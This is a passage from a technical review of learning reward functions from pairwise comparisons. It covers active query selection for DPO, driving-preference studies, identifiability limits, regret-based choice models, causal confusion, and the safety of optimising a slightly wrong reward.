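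| Selection rule | Gain in language model's average score | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large differences gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Learning about preferences can't fully explain this, because an even simpler rule did slightly better, with a gain of 0.137. It always paired an answer from a small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and counted the larger model's answer as better, without using a judge. The reward model trained on those pairs gained only 0.100, far less than with random selection.

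Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the comparisons. A question that reveals an unknown preference helps a reward model, while DPO seems to benefit more from clear examples of good and bad answers. Lindner (2023) had already argued in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that questions should aim to find good behaviour, and that the reward function need not be accurate everywhere. The supply of answers probably matters too. Oh and colleagues also looked for large differences, but they compared answers from a single model, where a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one.

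All three studies tested active selection with AI judges rather than human annotators. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the judge chose according to the logistic formula, so the reward model started with the correct model of the judge's choices.

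## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a person's values

In the driving experiments, a program learned from comparisons how a person weighs a few properties of a drive. Value learning is a more ambitious hope, in which an AI system infers what people want in general instead of following a fixed, hand-written objective. Comparisons are useful for this because people can often tell which of two outcomes is better without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. With well-chosen comparisons, a program can recover the rule from a modest number of answers and apply it to situations that nobody asked about.

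This works only if:

1. the program measures the features that people care about;
2. people's answers follow from their preferences, apart from random mistakes;
3. the answers determine what to do in new situations;
4. people have stable preferences that the questions do not change;
5. a slightly wrong reward function is still safe to optimise.

### Missing features

Sadigh tested the driving method on people as well as on simulated users. The program started with the same belief about everyone's reward weights and updated it using each person's answers to 10 queries. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving optimised for three sets of weights: the learned ones, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered version. They preferred the driving based on the learned weights. But most people ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh concluded that the study had not shown that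 people could personalise the car, and attributed this to limitations in the features and the simulator.

The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only by a limited amount. The ratings don't show whether the learned driving styles were personal, because people would probably rate any sensible style above a distorted copy of it. Having people rate driving based on somebody else's answers would have been a better test of personalisation.

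The small number of questions can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2018 Bıyık and Sadigh found that drivers' weights were still very close to one another after 150 queries. They attributed this to the task, which mainly models natural driving. In a second task, where a robot tossed a ball towards baskets, people fell into four groups with different preferences. Comparisons can evidently reveal differences between people when the task and the features allow those differences to show.

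One remedy for a poor list of features is to learn an extra feature from the answers. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added a small neural network to four hand-written driving features. They trained it separately for each of 15 drivers and tested it on 75 new comparisons. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the drivers, by 2% to 21%. The best trajectories for nearly all the drivers were almost identical with the hand-written features alone, but varied somewhat with the extra feature. For the one driver whose predictions did not improve, the new trajectory was unsafe.

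A learned feature can use only the information the designer supplies. The network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so it couldn't represent a preference for being in front. When Katz and colleagues added an input based on the gap along the road, one driver's learned feature showed this preference.

Another remedy is to ask people why they made each choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature whose weight times its difference between the trajectories is largest. Ten people answered 20 queries with the extra question and 20 without it, then compared the resulting driving in 10 new situations. They chose the driving learned with the extra question 74%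 of the time. People could pick only from the program's list of features, so the question makes better use of known features but can't identify a missing one.

Merker and colleagues' targeted queries have the same limitation. Their program also tells the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, this explanation and the targeted starting belief each improved the learned reward after 10 queries. The researchers had told participants the robot's four objectives, so the study tested how well the program recovers a known goal, not whether its features cover what people care about. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the explanations helped at first but performance later declined, because answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others.

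Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that listing every feature that could matter to people may be impossible. For example, someone may not want a robot to carry coffee around a laptop, but what counts as "around" depends on the person and the context. Bobu proposes that robots estimate how well their features explain a person's behaviour, because a poor fit can indicate a missing feature. Without this check, choices based on a missing feature just look inconsistent.

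### From answers to preferences

The choice model assumes that people usually pick the trajectory with the higher reward, and the answers can't confirm this. Suppose one person has weights w and tends to pick the better trajectory, while another has the opposite weights, −w, and tends to pick the worse one. Someone who avoids reward picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(+w·d)), which is the usual formula with its sign reversed. Replacing w with −w reverses the sign again:

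- Seeks reward, weights w: 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))
- Avoids reward, weights −w: 1 / (1 + exp(+(−w)·d)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

A passenger who likes speed and one who hates speed but tends to pick the ride they like less would answer every possible query with the same probabilities. Each answer therefore multiplies the probability the program assigns to each possibility by the same number, so their ratio never changes. The program can't tell the two passengers apart, whatever questions it chooses.

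Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about observed behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of how someone behaves is therefore not enough to determine what they want.

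Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't help identify their values. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. An explanation in which the planner ignores the reward is among the simplest of all.

The best reply is to assume that people pick what they prefer more often than not. This is enough to rule out the perverse passenger, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a program infer the rest. They point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. Their result shows that such assumptions can't come from observation alone.

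Smaller systematic errors are harder to rule out. The choice model of Merker and colleagues multiplies each weight by how much attention the person pays to that feature. The answers depend only on the product, so a weight of 2 with half attention produces the same answers as a weight of 1 with full attention. More questions of the same kind won't separate the two. The program needs information about what people attend to, or it has to direct their attention, as the explanations are meant to do.

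People may also judge something other than the total reward in a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

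regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that state onwards. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. The policies that they trained using the regret model also matched people's preferences better.

Sadigh's method assumes that people compare trajectories by total reward, but both trajectories in a query start from the same state, so the value of the starting state cancels. The total-reward and regret models then differ only in how they treat the end of each trajectory. Suppose trajectory A earns 4 more reward than B but ends in a state where a crash, with a reward of −10, is unavoidable. The total-reward model gives a 98% chance that the person picks A, and the regret model gives less than 1%. Longer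 trajectories that end at a natural stopping point would reduce this problem. The clips in the early RLHF experiments usually began in different states, so the value of the starting state also matters in those comparisons.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare trajectories by regret but a program assumes they compare total reward. The program then learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, and treats it as a reward. Since the best available action depends on the surroundings, an advantage learned on one road may not apply on another.

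### Situations that no question covered

If the two trajectories in every query have the same total for some feature, that feature's entry in d is always zero and its weight has no effect on w·d. The answers therefore don't reveal whether the weight is positive or negative. Sadigh's starting belief is symmetric, so the average for that weight stays at zero, and a planner that uses the average weights will ignore the feature. The samples still show that the weight is uncertain, but this affects the plan only if the planner takes the uncertainty into account.

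In the street-navigation task of Tung and colleagues, the true reward had weights of −5 on asphalt, −2 on grass and −0.1 on concrete before rescaling. If no route on a map crosses asphalt, people's answers can't reveal the asphalt penalty, which is the largest of the three. Varying the surroundings, as Tung and colleagues do, is a direct way to deal with this.

Safety precautions can create similar gaps. Merker and colleagues showed their queries in simulation because a real robot would need a safety filter, and people would then see only acceptable behaviour. They cite a 2026 paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy as finding that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

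When features always change together, the program can credit one feature with another's effect, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Suppose that in every query, the trajectory that keeps one unit more distance is also one unit slower, so d = (−1, 1) for speed and distance. Someone with weights (0, 1) cares only about distance. But the weights (−0.5, 0.5) also give w·d = 1, so both sets of weights assign the same answer a 73% probability. New comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. On an empty road, however, the second set makes the car drive slowly for no reason.

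Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behaviour. In Zhou and Bıyık's experiments with neural networks, better predictions did not clearly lead to better policies. One driver in the study by Katz and colleagues often chose trajectories in which the car moved backwards, and the reward learned with the hand-written features made the car start by reversing. The driver may have chosen those trajectories only because the alternatives were worse. Katz and colleagues show a query, built by maximising information gain, that offers a choice between repeatedly crashing into another car and leaving the road to drive backwards. They avoided such pairs by showing only trajectories that were optimal for some plausible set of weights.

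Active selection can help with causal confusion. For a query that changes only speed, d = (1, 0), and the first set of weights predicts a 50% chance of picking the faster trajectory while the second predicts 38%, so information gain would favour this query. This works only if the program measures both features and can find trajectories that vary them separately. A neural network has no such list of features. If every network in an ensemble has learned the same wrong explanation, the networks won't disagree, and the program will have no basis for selecting a query that tests it.

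### Moral dilemmas and changing preferences

Sadigh suggests using comparisons to learn what drivers would want in moral dilemmas, where both outcomes are bad. But these are the cases where people are least likely to have a settled preference to learn.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. They also describe a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side.

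Sadigh's belief update cannot represent an order effect, because it multiplies one factor for each answer and the product is the same in any order. If one dilemma changes how a person thinks about the next, the program will treat the change as a mistake or as evidence about fixed weights. The program also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so one early mistaken answer could change which dilemmas the person sees and, if the dilemmas influence the person, the values they end up with.

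Questions may also help people work out what they want. Basu and colleagues note that people might not know what they want until they see it. In their pilot study, people compared trajectories more consistently when they also had to name the most important feature. The estimated consistency, which multiplies the reward gap in the choice formula, was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. This may be partly because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare. Participants also felt that the extra questions made them better at comparing. This influence seems good, although the learned weights then describe the person after the questions rather than before.

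There is some evidence that people's preferences about ordinary driving are stable. Bıyık allowed each driver two sets of weights, in case their preferences switched between two modes, and found no significant difference between the sets. This evidence is weak because all the learned weights represented legal driving, which leaves little room for variation. Drivers did differ from one another in how much they cared about staying in the middle of the lane and away from the road's edge, but they had similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions.

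Pooling comparisons can also hide disagreement between people. Suppose half the population has a weight of 2 on some feature and the other half has −2. If A has one unit more of that feature than B, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second will pick A, so half the population picks it overall. A program that fits a single weight to everyone's answers will estimate a weight of zero and wrongly treat everyone as indifferent to the feature.

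Learning separate weights for each person avoids this error, and it works well for choices that affect only the passenger. But a moral dilemma on the road also affects pedestrians and other drivers, so someone has to decide whose weights the car should use, and comparisons can't settle that. Basic intuitions about rationality also vary between cultures, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, which makes it even harder to agree on which answers are mistakes. People may accept the assumption that they usually choose what they prefer, but they will probably disagree about more detailed assumptions about human error.

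### Optimising a nearly correct reward

If the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every possible trajectory, then the trajectory that maximises the learned reward has a true reward at most 2δ below that of the best trajectory. The learned reward can be at most δ too high for the chosen trajectory and at most δ too low for the best one.

It is difficult to learn a reward that is accurate for every possible trajectory. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its error is the error in the weights multiplied by the feature totals. Weights that are nearly right can therefore give a very wrong reward for a trajectory with extreme totals. An optimiser searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward, so it is likely to pick one whose reward is overestimated. The KL penalty in RLHF partly addresses this problem.

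A small error in reward can also cause an accident. Sadigh studied this in simulation, although the error was in the car's model of another driver and not in the car's own goal. The autonomous car predicts a human driver's actions by assuming that the driver maximises a learned reward. Sadigh allowed the driver's true reward to differ from the learned one by up to δ, then searched for the actions that would be worst for the car. By the same reasoning as above, the driver might take any actions whose learned reward is within 2δ of the predicted best.

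In a lane change, the car first became unsafe at an error of 0.11. At an intersection, it became unsafe at 0.025, and the two cars collided at 0.05.

Sadigh collected 100 comparisons to estimate how large the error might be in practice. If a person prefers trajectory A although the learned reward for trajectory B is 0.3 higher, the errors on the two trajectories must differ by at least 0.3. Sadigh used many such answers to estimate how the errors are distributed, and chose a bound of 0.1 based on that estimate. This bound is just low enough for the lane change, but four times the level at which the intersection failed.

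The bound of 0.1 is rough. The calculation makes no allowance for mistaken answers, so a misclick counts as an error in the learned reward and can make the estimate too high. The bound also does not cover all errors. Sadigh gives a confidence level of 0.74, but the definitions leave it unclear whether this is the confidence or the tolerated chance of a larger error. Even on the more favourable reading, about a quarter of comparisons would involve an error larger than the bound. Sadigh also acknowledges that what people prefer in a comparison may differ from how they would drive, as it did for the students who wanted a more defensive style than their own.

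The test also assumes the worst case, because it searches for the most harmful actions that the error allows, and a real driver may never take them. But the gap between the two thresholds would matter to a designer even if the estimate of 0.1 were exact. The error threshold was more than four times as high for the lane change as for the intersection, so a learned model that passes the test in one situation may not be accurate enough for another.
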